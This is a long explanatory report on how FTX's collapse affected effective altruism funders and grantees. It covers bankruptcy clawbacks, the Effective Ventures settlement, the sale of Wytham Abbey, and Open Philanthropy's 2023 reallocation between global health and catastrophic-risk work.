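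Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism and HelixNano together accounted for $38.9 million, about 30% of everything the Future Fund had promised by June 2022. If the fund had already paid most of that, the remaining need was much smaller than the total promised. If it had not, replacing every small grant would still have left a large shortfall.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy does not publish their names, and people who gave up a project had little reason to write about it. Kettnaker's experience is known because a reporter found him. A survey of Future Fund grantees could show how many others there were, but grantees would have to trust whoever ran it with details of their finances, and many were worried about demands for repayment.

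## Grants already paid, demands for their return, and the Effective Ventures settlement

Grantees who had already received their Future Fund money were also at risk, because they might have to return it. After the bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022, FTX's new managers had to collect as much as they could for customers and other creditors, and one way to do this was to claw back past payments. Grantees who kept spending risked owing money they no longer had, but stopping could mean giving up a project unnecessarily if nobody ever asked for the money back.

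A recipient who knew nothing about a fraud can still lose a clawback case, because the law is meant to share losses fairly among creditors as well as to undo deliberate wrongdoing.

### Preferences and fraudulent conveyances

A preference claim covers payments in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from about 13 August 2022. It stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full and leaving the rest to share what remains. If FTX had paid a supplier $100,000 in September and its other creditors later recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the estate could have taken back enough to leave the supplier with about $40,000. A grantee might fare worse, since an insolvent company is supposed to pay its debts before it makes donations.

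A fraudulent conveyance claim can cover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing under federal law, and earlier ones under some state laws. The estate can win by proving that FTX moved money to keep it from creditors. It can also win without proving intent if FTX was insolvent when it paid and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. Grants are vulnerable to this second kind of claim because the work they fund, such as pandemic research, may greatly benefit the world but doesn't bring money back to FTX.

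The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all its grants fell within the two-year period. The 90-day limit affected only whether the estate had an additional claim. In a hypothetical example, two researchers, Anna and Ben, each received $60,000 from one of the bankrupt companies.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Date of payment | 10 May 2022 | 20 September 2022 |
| Days before the bankruptcy filing | 185 | 52 |
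| Preference claim | No, too early | Possible |
| Fraudulent conveyance claim | Possible | Possible |
| Estate's deadline to sue | November 2024 | November 2024 |

The estate would have an advantage against Ben, because the law presumes that a company was insolvent during its last 90 days. To win against Anna, its lawyers would have to show that FTX was already insolvent in May, or that the people running it were trying to put money out of creditors' reach. The SEC's allegation that Alameda had borrowed billions of dollars from FTX suggests the lawyers might have succeeded, but recovering $60,000 might not have been worth the work.

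It also mattered who had sent the money. Some grants came from Alameda or another bankrupt company, and others came from FTX Foundation Inc., a nonprofit that had not filed for bankruptcy. The estate can pursue money that passed through such an intermediary, but a later recipient has a defence if they gave value for it in good faith and did not know the original transfer could be reversed. This defence probably protects a grantee's employees and suppliers, who gave work or goods in exchange, but it was much less clear whether it protected grantees themselves.

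Even the dates were uncertain in such cases. If FTX had given the foundation the money in July and the foundation had paid Ben in September, the July transfer might be the one that counted for the 90-day period, and Ben would then escape the preference claim. He could not find out when FTX had moved the money.

### Advice from Open Philanthropy's lawyers

Molly Kovite, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, explained these rules on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the filing. Grantees had sent her many questions, most of which she could not answer. Open Philanthropy was her only client, so she could not give legal advice to anyone else. Some questions were outside her expertise, and others depended on facts that were not yet public.

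She could still describe the law in general terms, share a longer explainer that outside lawyers had helped write, and warn people that the process would take years. She did not discuss the ethics of keeping the money. Her husband had received a Future Fund grant more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, and the couple had decided not to commit any more of it for the time being. She acknowledged that this was an easy decision for them because it made little difference to their finances.

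Kovite wrote in the post that the bankruptcy process would "probably ask" people to return money they had received from the bankrupt companies since about 11 August. A reader replied that other lawyers thought preference claims very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Kovite then clarified that she had meant a demand letter, which costs the estate almost nothing to send. Recipients of small grants could also get a letter, but anyone who did could still negotiate or offer a defence. She added that her statement did not apply, at least for the moment, to people whose money had come from FTX Foundation Inc.

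Some grantees could face a demand for repayment from the bankruptcy estate and also have a claim against it. For example, if a grantee had received half of a grant in September and was due the rest in January, the estate might demand the first half back while the grantee claimed the second half as a creditor. Kovite told grantees with binding agreements that they might have a claim for unpaid money, though it was unclear whether any would be left for them.

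On 19 December 2022, FTX announced a process for returning money voluntarily, which it presented as a way to recover funds quickly for customers and creditors, according to the law firm Debevoise's note *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023). In a post about the process, Molly Kovite (2022) wrote that it might suit grantees who urgently wanted to give the money back, but that they should get a written release of claims in exchange, because otherwise they might repay a grant and later face a second demand for it. She strongly recommended talking to a bankruptcy lawyer first, and said Open Philanthropy's legal team was compiling a list of legal service providers for people who wanted to explore this option.

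Commenters on that post pointed out that taxes made the timing of repayment important. One said that an American who counted a grant as self-employment income for 2022 and repaid it in 2023 might owe Social Security and Medicare taxes for 2022 and never get them back. On a $50,000 grant, those taxes come to about $7,000. The commenter was not certain and advised people to ask a tax lawyer before the end of December.

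General guidance of this kind cost Open Philanthropy little and probably helped a lot of people, but a grantee with a demand letter needed their own lawyer. In September 2023, when letters were already going out, Hnyk (2023) asked in *Looking for someone dealing with the FTX clawbacks etc* whether anyone had found a US lawyer or a support group. One person replied that some grantees had set up a Slack workspace but had not made much progress. Kovite's team put together resources for affected charities, and she had said early on that she was trying to organise legal support for the grantees in most difficulty. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many people got such support. Paying for independent lawyers would have cost far less than the insurance it had refused to offer and been less likely to attract claims.

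### Demand letters and the Madoff precedent

The Daily Hodl (2023) reported that in February 2023 FTX's managers asked recipients of contributions to return them by the end of the month. The managers reserved the right to sue for any money not returned by then, with interest counted only from the day they started a case. FTX had also warned that donating an equal sum to charity would not stop it from seeking the original payment.

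Kovite's readers looked for clues in the bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff's investment firm, a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in 2008. According to one commenter, the trustee in that case preferred negotiation to lawsuits and dropped or never brought 533 claims against people who could show hardship. The usual benchmark for recipients who had acted in good faith was 95% of the disputed money, but he accepted about 58% from Hadassah, a charity, because full repayment might have closed a hospital. If FTX's lawyers followed this example, a grantee with no savings could hope for leniency, but a large organisation with other donors probably could not.

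### The Effective Ventures settlement

Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours, Longview and other projects. The projects had their own leaders and budgets but were not separate legal entities. If FTX's estate sued over money FTX had given to one project, it would be suing a charity that also held the other projects' money.

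The British charity told its regulator about the bankruptcy on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees set this money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, which people can seek before handling money that may come from crime. One trustee was chief executive of FTX's foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so the other trustees excluded them from decisions about the bankruptcy. The regulator concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, although it found weaknesses in how the charity had previously identified conflicts of interest.

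Both charities reached agreements with the estate in late 2023. On 14 November, Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that FTX had asked the court to approve the American charity's agreement. A month later, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid a combined $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

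| Charity | Amount repaid | Share of total | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | About $22.54 million | 84% | No public breakdown |
| British | $4,246,503 (£3,340,021) | 16% | FTX money set aside in 2022 |
| Both | $26,786,503 | 100% | FTX, or donors who agreed to this use |

The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, according to a commenter who had read the court papers, and the estate gave up its claim to that money. The charity therefore returned about 89% of the total. The older claims were much weaker because most of the money had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent so early.

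The same commenter thought the charity had probably agreed to repay all the 2022 money because it had no workable defence. It might also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of fighting FTX's victims in court. Given its finances, it had little reason to expect the leniency Hadassah had received. The British charity alone got £39 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2023, about 64% of its donations and grants. Even without a formal guarantee, having such a rich and obvious backer may have weakened the American charity's position in negotiations.

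The court papers also indicate how much the Future Fund had paid before it collapsed. Of the American charity's $22.5 million, $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship and about $1.5 million for two smaller projects. Most of the other $18.5 million was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, to which the Future Fund had promised about $29 million by June 2022. If most of that money came from those awards, the fund had paid roughly half or more of three of its largest commitments.

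### Who paid for the settlement

When news of the American agreement came out, Robinson assured donors that new donations would not go towards it and that none of the projects would have to contribute more. In December he added that all the money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the support of its original donors.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2024) confirms that the British charity paid the estate from the FTX money it had set aside. The American charity had presumably spent some of its FTX money by November 2022, so it probably needed another donor's help, but it did not say whose or how much.

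Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American payment. This is plausible because Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to Effective Ventures, and so the most likely to have money there that it could agree to redirect. But Open Philanthropy's public records do not confirm the guess.

Open Philanthropy lists two general support grants to Effective Ventures, totalling $11,425,000. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation* dates them to December 2022, eleven months before the American charity's settlement with the FTX estate. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,406,887 to the American charity in November 2023, the month of the settlement, but Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* gives the purpose as support for the centre's work. A grant of $2,360,192 in June 2023 had the same purpose. These two grants come to $5.8 million,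 about a quarter of what the American charity paid the estate. None of the grant descriptions mentions FTX.

Two other figures are close to the British payment of £3,340,021, probably by coincidence. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a grant of $3,342,240 to the British charity in November 2023, but that grant was in dollars and was for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The British charity also owed Open Philanthropy £3,352,129 in June 2023, apparently unused funding for a shared office in London.

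The lack of a matching grant is only weak evidence against Habryka's guess, because Open Philanthropy could have let the charity redirect money from an old grant instead of making a new one. Open Philanthropy may have paid most of the $22.5 million, a small part of it or none of it.

Robinson's total also leaves out some of the settlement's costs. The Atlas Fellowship had spent money through the British charity, while FTX's grant for it was in the American charity's accounts. When the American charity set aside what was left of that grant, the British one had to cover a deficit of £1,403,659 from its unrestricted funds. It covered another £137,524 for Project Solve, a programme for young people that closed after losing FTX, its only funder. In total, the British charity spent about £1.5 million of general funds, some of which may also have come from Open Philanthropy, on work that FTX was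 supposed to finance.

On the day he announced the settlement, Robinson said that Effective Ventures would turn its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two. He thought FTX's collapse had made the disadvantages of keeping them together much more obvious.

### Total recoveries and the deadline

In 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly Kovite (2024) pointed grantees to the examiner's findings on charities. FTX's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had sought to recover the largest first. The estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

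Effective Ventures accounted for about 38% of the $70 million, and the other nonprofits had repaid less than $1 million each on average. The total was about half of the $140 million that the FTX Foundation said it had given away by October 2022. However, the estate's list may have included donations from other parts of FTX, so it is not possible to calculate what share of the Future Fund's own payments the estate recovered.

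The lawyers had decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing further. If a lawsuit cost $40,000 and had an 80% chance of success, for example, it would make sense only for grants above $50,000. Letters cost so little that the estate could send them to almost anyone. Kovite did not know where the lawyers drew the line, but she knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters. About 45% of the Future Fund's awards up to June 2022 were below $50,000, so many grantees may have worried for months about claims that the estate was never going to take to court.

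By 2024 FTX's managers also expected to pay ordinary creditors in full, which raised the question of why charities should return anything. An anonymous forum user argued that a charity that repaid a grant could usually join the creditors and might get the money back. Another user doubted this because a donor receives nothing in exchange for a donation, so a court might not accept the charity as a creditor. A charity that had signed a settlement had probably given up any right to join the creditors anyway. Charities that repaid early, when creditors seemed likely to lose most of their money, may have been worse off than those that waited.

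Some people thought the law itself was unfair to nonprofits, and one forum user noted that several judges had called for changes. Another replied that if the law protected gifts made more than a few months before a bankruptcy, people who knew their company was failing would have a reason to give its money away. Charities had also benefited from the grants they had spent, while FTX's victims had not. This is a strong argument for recovering at least part of a large grant, but a weaker one for recovering a student's stipend, where legal fees could use up most of what the estate recovered.

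Another charity, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, settled shortly before the deadline for lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) put the foundation's and the bank's settlements at about $21 million combined. The bank was to pay $12.77 million of that, leaving about $8 million from the foundation, which brought the known total from charities to about $78 million.

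The estate let the November 2024 deadline pass, apparently without seeking an extension. Molly Kovite wrote that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement giving the estate more time. A demand letter did not extend the deadline, even if the grantee had replied and started to negotiate. She again reminded readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments, which may be one reason so few grantees have described their cases.

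A grantee in New Zealand commented that the time limit there was six years and that the estate might in theory still sue under local law, though this seemed unlikely for a small grant. Another grantee had kept the money until the deadline passed and then donated all of it to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly.

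## Wytham Abbey, a grant that fell below the new bar

Karnofsky estimated that about 45% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist funding had gone to grants that would have fallen below the new bar. For most of these grants, Open Philanthropy could only decide whether to renew them. Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, was an exception because Effective Ventures, which had bought it as a conference centre with Open Philanthropy's money, could still sell it.

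### The purchase

Good Ventures lists two grants totalling £17,324,697, or about $23.2 million, for buying, renovating and running the Abbey. Effective Ventures completed the purchase on 1 April 2022 at a recorded cost of £14,976,340, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022). The house dates from the fifteenth century and has 27 bedrooms, eight reception rooms and about 23 acres of grounds, according to Zoopla's *27 bed detached house for sale*.

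The idea came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of Effective Ventures. As a doctoral student he had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre in Germany, and he wanted a similar place for people asking what is most important to do in the world. He estimated that owning a venue would cost between moderately less and slightly more than renting, so saving money was only part of the argument. He mainly hoped that a venue whose staff handled the logistics would lead to valuable workshops that nobody would otherwise have organised.

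Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had some evidence that such events mattered. In a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many had been strongly influenced by events they attended in person. Rented venues near the main centres of effective altruism often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, and suitable ones filled up far in advance. Zabel put the amount at risk in the low millions, because Effective Ventures could resell the house if the project failed.

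Zabel was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, so the person who proposed the grant and the person who assessed it both sat on the recipient's board. Open Philanthropy could have asked someone else to investigate a grant this large, though a funder can learn a lot from having an employee on a grantee's board.

### The public criticism

The New Yorker mentioned the purchase in August 2022, but few people in effective altruism seem to have noticed until early December, when a critic's tweet started a long argument on their forum. By then FTX had failed and many Future Fund grantees were short of money. Effective Ventures said none of the money for the Abbey had come from FTX.

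Some readers were angry that a movement known for its focus on cost-effectiveness had bought a country house. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Open Philanthropy usually published a grant within three months of the first payment, but it had not published this one eight months after the purchase. Zabel blamed a backlog. Cotton-Barratt had planned to announce the project once it was ready for applications from event organisers.

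Defenders often described the problem as one of "optics", or how the purchase looked to outsiders. One critic found that insulting. Commenting on Effective Ventures' later notice that it would sell, *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the critic argued that the public is right to think worse of an organisation that spends heavily on a "vanity project" and does not share its cost-benefit analysis.

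### Why Open Philanthropy asked for a sale

Berger said in March 2024 that the grant request came while FTX's commitments were keeping Open Philanthropy's bar low, and that the grant would no longer have qualified after the collapse. Zabel dated Open Philanthropy's commitment to the grant to November 2021, three months before the Future Fund opened, so some of FTX's giving was still a forecast at the time.

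Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures had agreed beforehand that if the centre did not prove cost-effective enough, Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale, and the proceeds would support Effective Ventures' continuing work. Open Philanthropy made that request in early 2024.

In the comments on the notice, the Open Philanthropy employee who led the reassessment wrote that the Abbey saved money on events that would have happened anyway, made some additional events possible, and may have improved others. Under Open Philanthropy's new bar, these benefits were worth clearly less than the Abbey's running costs, even before counting the money tied up in the building. Under the bar used before November 2022, they would have comfortably exceeded the running costs.

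The Abbey had hosted seven groups on a trial basis by June 2022 and about 30 workshops and conferences over the following year. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) planned about 40 for the year to June 2024 but held about 20 before the project closed that spring, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

The project's operating fund spent £964,251 in that last year, or about £48,000 per event. Investing the £15 million elsewhere at a 5% return would have earned about £750,000, which adds about £37,000 per event. The total of roughly £86,000 is above the top of Zabel's range for rented venues, about £75,000, although the Abbey's costs also covered services that a rented venue might charge for separately. With 40 events and the same total cost, the figure would have been £43,000. The project needed frequent events to keep the cost of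 each one down, and there was less money for events after FTX failed.

### The sale

Effective Ventures made the final decision, but it could not easily have refused. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, and the charity would have needed another donor to keep the Abbey open. The charity's trustees also planned to close it once its projects were independent.

In summer 2024 Effective Ventures listed the house at its original purchase price, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). It later cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts and completed the sale on 11 November 2025.

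| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recorded cost, April 2022 | £14,976,340 |
| First asking price, summer 2024 | The original purchase price |
| Final guide price | £5,950,000 |
| Sale price, November 2025 | £6,000,000 |
| Loss on the building | £8,976,340, or 60% |

Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the sale price as £5.95 million, probably because that was the guide price. The table leaves out inflation, selling costs and the upkeep of an empty building, which came to about £285,000 in the year to June 2025.

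Most of the project's loss came from the resale. The grants exceeded the sale price by £11.3 million, or about £200,000 for each of the roughly 57 events. If the house had sold for what it cost, the loss per event would have been about £41,000. Open Philanthropy stopped funding the centre because of its higher bar, but FTX's failure does not explain the 60% fall in the house's price. Effective Ventures blamed the fall on the market for country estates, and chose not to wait for a recovery because that would have meant speculating on property.

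Effective Ventures said it would split the proceeds between high-impact charities and its own costs, but it does not appear to have published a breakdown. A commenter in *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey* had argued that a sale would in effect return money to Open Philanthropy. If Effective Ventures needed £10 million from Open Philanthropy and received £6 million from a sale, Open Philanthropy could give it £4 million and spend the other £6 million elsewhere. By that reasoning, Open Philanthropy recovered at most about a third of its grant.

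### The case for keeping it

Cotton-Barratt admitted in 2024 that he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that the Abbey had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped. But he thought the project was improving as its staff gained experience. His best guess was that continued funding would look unwise by 2026 and quite wise by the early 2030s, when a larger community would need more events. He thought it reasonable for Open Philanthropy not to judge the project by that standard, and added that AI timelines could complicate this assessment.

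An organiser of a 2023 research retreat at the Abbey thought people were judging it by its appearance. The organiser wrote that Forum users had raised almost no objections to rented venues, even when these cost more per person per day. A commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* called the argument "bikeshedding", which means spending the most time on whatever is easiest to have an opinion about. That may explain the number of comments, but the £17 million grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards and deserved scrutiny.

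Habryka's objection was more practical. He expected Effective Ventures either to leave the house empty for a long time while waiting for a buyer or to sell it at a huge loss, so he thought it should keep holding events there while it looked for one. The house stood empty for about 18 months and still sold at a huge loss.

The accounts partly support his proposal. Running the Abbey cost about £964,000 in its last year, but leaving it empty still cost £285,000, so closing it saved only about £680,000 a year. Over 20 events, that is £34,000 each, towards the lower end of what rented venues cost. Advance bookings might have deterred some buyers, though Habryka doubted this because sales of such houses usually take months anyway.

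He also suspected that Open Philanthropy was selling to protect its reputation. The employee who led the reassessment denied this, ranking public relations among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, behind the Abbey's track record and practical limits such as the number of bathrooms. This is the only detailed account from someone who did the analysis, and the figures for 2023–24 are consistent with it. But the employee conceded that a more favourable result would have led to a closer look at the wider reputational effects, and that Open Philanthropy's leaders might have rejected a recommendation to continue.

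### Berger's argument about hindsight

Berger did not think a grant was a mistake just because it fell below a bar Open Philanthropy raised later. He argued that if a funder's expected funding halves and all its old grants still look good, it had been spending too cautiously.

This is right as a general rule. If a funder's bar is 10 units of good per $1,000, it should accept grants worth 11, 12 and 13. If a shock then raises the bar to 14, all three fall below it, but refusing them earlier would still have wasted good opportunities. However, one could make the same argument for almost any weak grant from 2021, so it cannot show that this one was sensible when Open Philanthropy made it.

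It also works better for a research grant than for a building. A funder can let a research grant end without further loss, but it may lose millions when it sells a property. A funder unsure how much other donors will give should account for that possible loss before buying and compare buying with renting temporarily.

Let p be the chance that the expected money arrives, L the loss on resale if it does not, and c the cost of renting for a year, including any good events that don't happen as a result. If the funder will know after a year whether the money is coming, and would sell if it is not, waiting is better when

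c < (1 − p) × L.

Suppose a funder is 90% confident that it will have the money it expects. If having to resell would lose it £2 million, it should wait only if the delay costs less than £200,000. If the loss would be £9 million, the limit rises to £900,000. A one-year delay would have been just long enough, because Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021 and FTX failed in November 2022.

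Nobody could have known in 2021 that the loss would be £9 million, and Zabel had thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost. But even a one in five chance of losing £9 million, with a £2 million loss otherwise, gives an average loss of £3.4 million and a limit of £340,000. Since Cotton-Barratt expected owning and renting to cost about the same, the purchase had to produce extra workshops worth at least that much in its first year. It may have done so by the standards of 2021, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an estimate. Zabel later wrote that for a similar grant she would want to model the cost, including resale, in more detail.

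The type of building also mattered, because few people want a 27-bedroom listed house. Effective Ventures did better with Lakeside, a smaller property in Oxford, which had a recorded cost of about £1.49 million and brought in at most £1.28 million, a loss of at least 14%. A lease, or a building that more buyers wanted, would have reduced the financial loss from being wrong about FTX. The agreement on a future sale was useful because it settled in advance when Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale and where the money would go, but it could not guarantee a price.

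### Harm to other people's reputations

Berger thought he had made a mistake by not objecting to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, so he thought it was not his place to stop it. He had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and damage people and organisations that had nothing to do with the purchase. Zabel had similar regrets. Her team had discussed how the grant would reflect on Open Philanthropy, but had paid too little attention to how it might affect others.

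The size of this damage is unknown. The 2024 reassessment found that some organisations might avoid holding events at the Abbey because they didn't want to be associated with it, although some of them were more worried about being linked to effective altruism in general. In February 2026 Civil Society still called Effective Ventures a "crypto-backed charity" in a headline, though it reported in the article that the £17 million for the Abbey was not crypto money.

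Habryka feared that funders who worry about appearances will make worse decisions. He imagined GiveWell refusing to recommend its most cost-effective charity because the charity worked on sanitation, which donors found disgusting. Another commenter replied that a scandal can severely reduce a movement's ability to do good, so a funder that cares about results has to take that risk into account.

Cotton-Barratt offered a reasonable compromise in which public relations could influence a decision without determining it. A grant worth twice the bar can still be worth making despite a good deal of embarrassment, but one worth only 5% more than the bar cannot. He thought Berger's regret was consistent with this, since Open Philanthropy had considered the Abbey a marginal grant. He also suggested that most of the reputational damage had already happened by 2024, which would make it a much better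 reason not to buy the Abbey than to sell it.

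## The 2023 decision on dividing money between causes

Karnofsky's new bar helped staff choose among longtermist requests. Open Philanthropy still had to decide how much money longtermist work should get compared with global health, farm animal welfare and science, and it examined that question in an internal review.

Berger said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had decided in autumn 2022 to review how it divided money between causes. He explained that longtermist programmes had grown enough to use more money well, and that after the fall in assets, money for one portfolio came more directly at the expense of the other. He did not list FTX among the reasons, although its collapse became central to the review's conclusion. He promised an updated "house view" on the split by the end of 2023.

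Staff made a recommendation, and Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say. Berger wrote in March 2024 that both had become more involved, especially Tuna, and that their views now influenced some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, Tuna said that her heart had been in global health for most of her time in philanthropy. She said the urgency of AI risk became real to her as she watched the technology progress and listened to the colleagues who knew it best. She did not specifically discuss the 2023 decision.

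The review also delayed work on lead poisoning. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run its grants in that area, but it waited because nobody knew how large the health budget would be. The work got its own budget six months later, and Berger came to see the delay as a mistake.

### How losing a funder changes the value of a dollar

Berger's main argument for spending more on catastrophic risks started from the loss of the Future Fund, which had been expected to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic funding for the field fell by more than half. If donors fund the best projects first, a field with less money has better projects left to fund.

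Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it usually assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of additional good. If F is total funding and k is a constant, the good done is

V = k ln F,

and the value of one more dollar is

dV/dF = k / F.

A 1% fall in funding therefore makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, and halving the funding makes it twice as valuable. If the field expected $50 billion in total, including $30 billion from the Future Fund, losing the Future Fund's share would leave $20 billion and make an extra dollar 2.5 times as valuable (50/20).

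An extra dollar gains less value if returns diminish more slowly. If the good done grows with the square root of funding (F), the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/√F, and the same loss multiplies that value by only 1.6. The increase is also smaller if the lost grants would have done less good than other donors' grants. If each Future Fund dollar would have achieved half as much as another donor's, the missing $30 billion was equivalent to $15 billion, and effective funding fell from $35 billion to $20 billion.

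| What a Future Fund dollar would have achieved | Rise in value, logarithmic returns | Rise in value, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| As much as other donors' dollars | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Half as much | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| A fifth as much | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The value of an extra dollar rises in every case but more than doubles in only one. Berger himself gave a reason to doubt that case when he wrote that he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of grantmaking in the FTX era. If many of those grants were wasteful, their loss added fewer good projects to the ones Open Philanthropy could fund.

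Actual commitments in 2022 give a similar ratio, so the forecast of tens of billions matters less than it seems. By September 2022 the Future Fund had committed at least as much as a year's worth of Open Philanthropy's published longtermist grants. Its collapse therefore cut the two funders' combined longtermist giving by at least half, though the drop would be somewhat smaller if other donors were included.

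The collapse made an extra dollar more valuable than it was when FTX's money was expected, but not necessarily more valuable than it was before FTX. Suppose Open Philanthropy had settled its split in 2020, when it expected $20 billion for the field, and the forecast had then risen to $50 billion because of FTX and fallen back to $20 billion. An extra dollar would be worth what it was in 2020, so the old split would be right again. The collapse was a good reason to abandon any plan that relied on FTX's money, but a weaker reason to give catastrophic risks more than their historical 30%. Berger did not say how much the forecast had influenced the earlier split.

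The formula also isn't enough to compare the two portfolios. If the marginal risk grant had been worth a tenth as much as the marginal health grant, multiplying its value by 2.5 would make it worth only a quarter as much, and the next dollar should still go to health. To compare them, Open Philanthropy would need to estimate how many healthy years for people alive now are worth a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and it did not publish such an estimate with the decision.

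A simple model shows how a donor might respond when other donors to one cause disappear. Suppose the donor has $20 billion to divide between health and catastrophic risks, which have the same logarithmic returns, and other donors give $10 billion to each. The donor should split its money evenly, so that each cause gets $20 billion in total. If the other risk donors disappear, $30 billion remains, and the donor should raise its risk spending from $10 billion to $15 billion and cut its health spending from $10 billion to $5 billion, so that each cause gets $15 billion. An extra dollar is now worth a third more in both causes, so the bar for health grants rises too, even though no health donor has left.

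Berger also considered the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. Governments had become more willing to act, he expected AI to change the world more than he had previously thought, and other philanthropists still gave little to reduce its risks. These would have been reasons to spend more on AI even if FTX had survived.

### Why health grants were more exposed

The second argument was about how much grants vary in value. Berger thought health grants clustered near the funding bar, while some risk-reduction grants were far above it and others far below.

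Suppose a health portfolio and a risk portfolio each have $100 million of grants that clear a bar of 10 units of good per $1,000. The health money is spread evenly over grants worth 10 to 14 units, and the risk money over grants worth 10 to 50. Raising the bar to 12 excludes half the health spending but only 5% of the risk spending. A donor that has lost part of its assets should therefore cut health spending more, even if it values both causes as much as before.

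In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen applied the same reasoning within the health portfolio, which Oehlsen then led. They expected GiveWell's grants to be especially sensitive to a higher bar, partly because GiveWell had many other donors, who would fund its best opportunities and leave weaker ones for Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that those donors would give $421 million in 2024, compared with about $117 million five years earlier.

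How quickly returns fall also depends on the type of work. A charity that distributes malaria drugs can often reach more children at a similar cost, so its returns fall slowly as it grows. Research and advocacy depend more on finding a few suitable people, so the first grants may be excellent and later ones much worse. In farm animal welfare, which had few other donors, some of the best projects might have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

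GiveWell's share was also easier to cut for practical reasons, apart from any difference in the quality of its grants. Open Philanthropy had already promised its programme officers about 75% of the money its in-house health programmes planned to spend in 2024. Berger and Oehlsen usually deferred to programme officers within an agreed budget, so they expected some in-house grants to fall below the new bar in their own judgement.

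### A higher health bar and less money for GiveWell

In July 2022, Open Philanthropy's health bar was roughly 1,100x to 1,200x. By October 2023, staff had raised it to slightly over 2,000x, an increase of about 75% to 90%, which Berger rounded to a factor of two.

At the 2,000x bar, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumes that a 1% rise in income is equally valuable at any income. For someone earning $50,000, that rise is worth $500, so a dollar that raises four people's incomes by 1% for a year just meets the bar. Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so it would now pay at most about $50 to save one, down from $83 to $91 under the old bar.

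Berger and Oehlsen gave three causes for the increase. Assets were still about a third below their level at the end of 2021. After the review, health had less money than they had expected, about the same as in 2021. And staff had found better opportunities in newer programmes such as air quality in South Asia and foreign aid policy, so weaker grants no longer qualified for funding. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

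Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022. It then committed $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. It paid several years in advance so that GiveWell could plan, and it intended to maintain or increase its in-house health programmes. GiveWell estimated that its top charities prevented a death for around $5,000. At that price, the $250 million cut from yearly funding could have prevented about 50,000 deaths a year, although Open Philanthropy expected to do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

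GiveWell (2023) warned that it would need strong growth in donations to make up the difference. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy’s 2023-2025 funding of $300 million* said that other donors had given roughly $250 million in 2022 and that GiveWell hoped they would give $500 million by 2025. *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024* reported that they gave $255 million in 2023 and $307 million in 2024. The 2024 figure was below $345 million, the 25th percentile of GiveWell's forecast. The increase in other donors' giving from 2022 to 2024 replaced less than a quarter of the annual cut.

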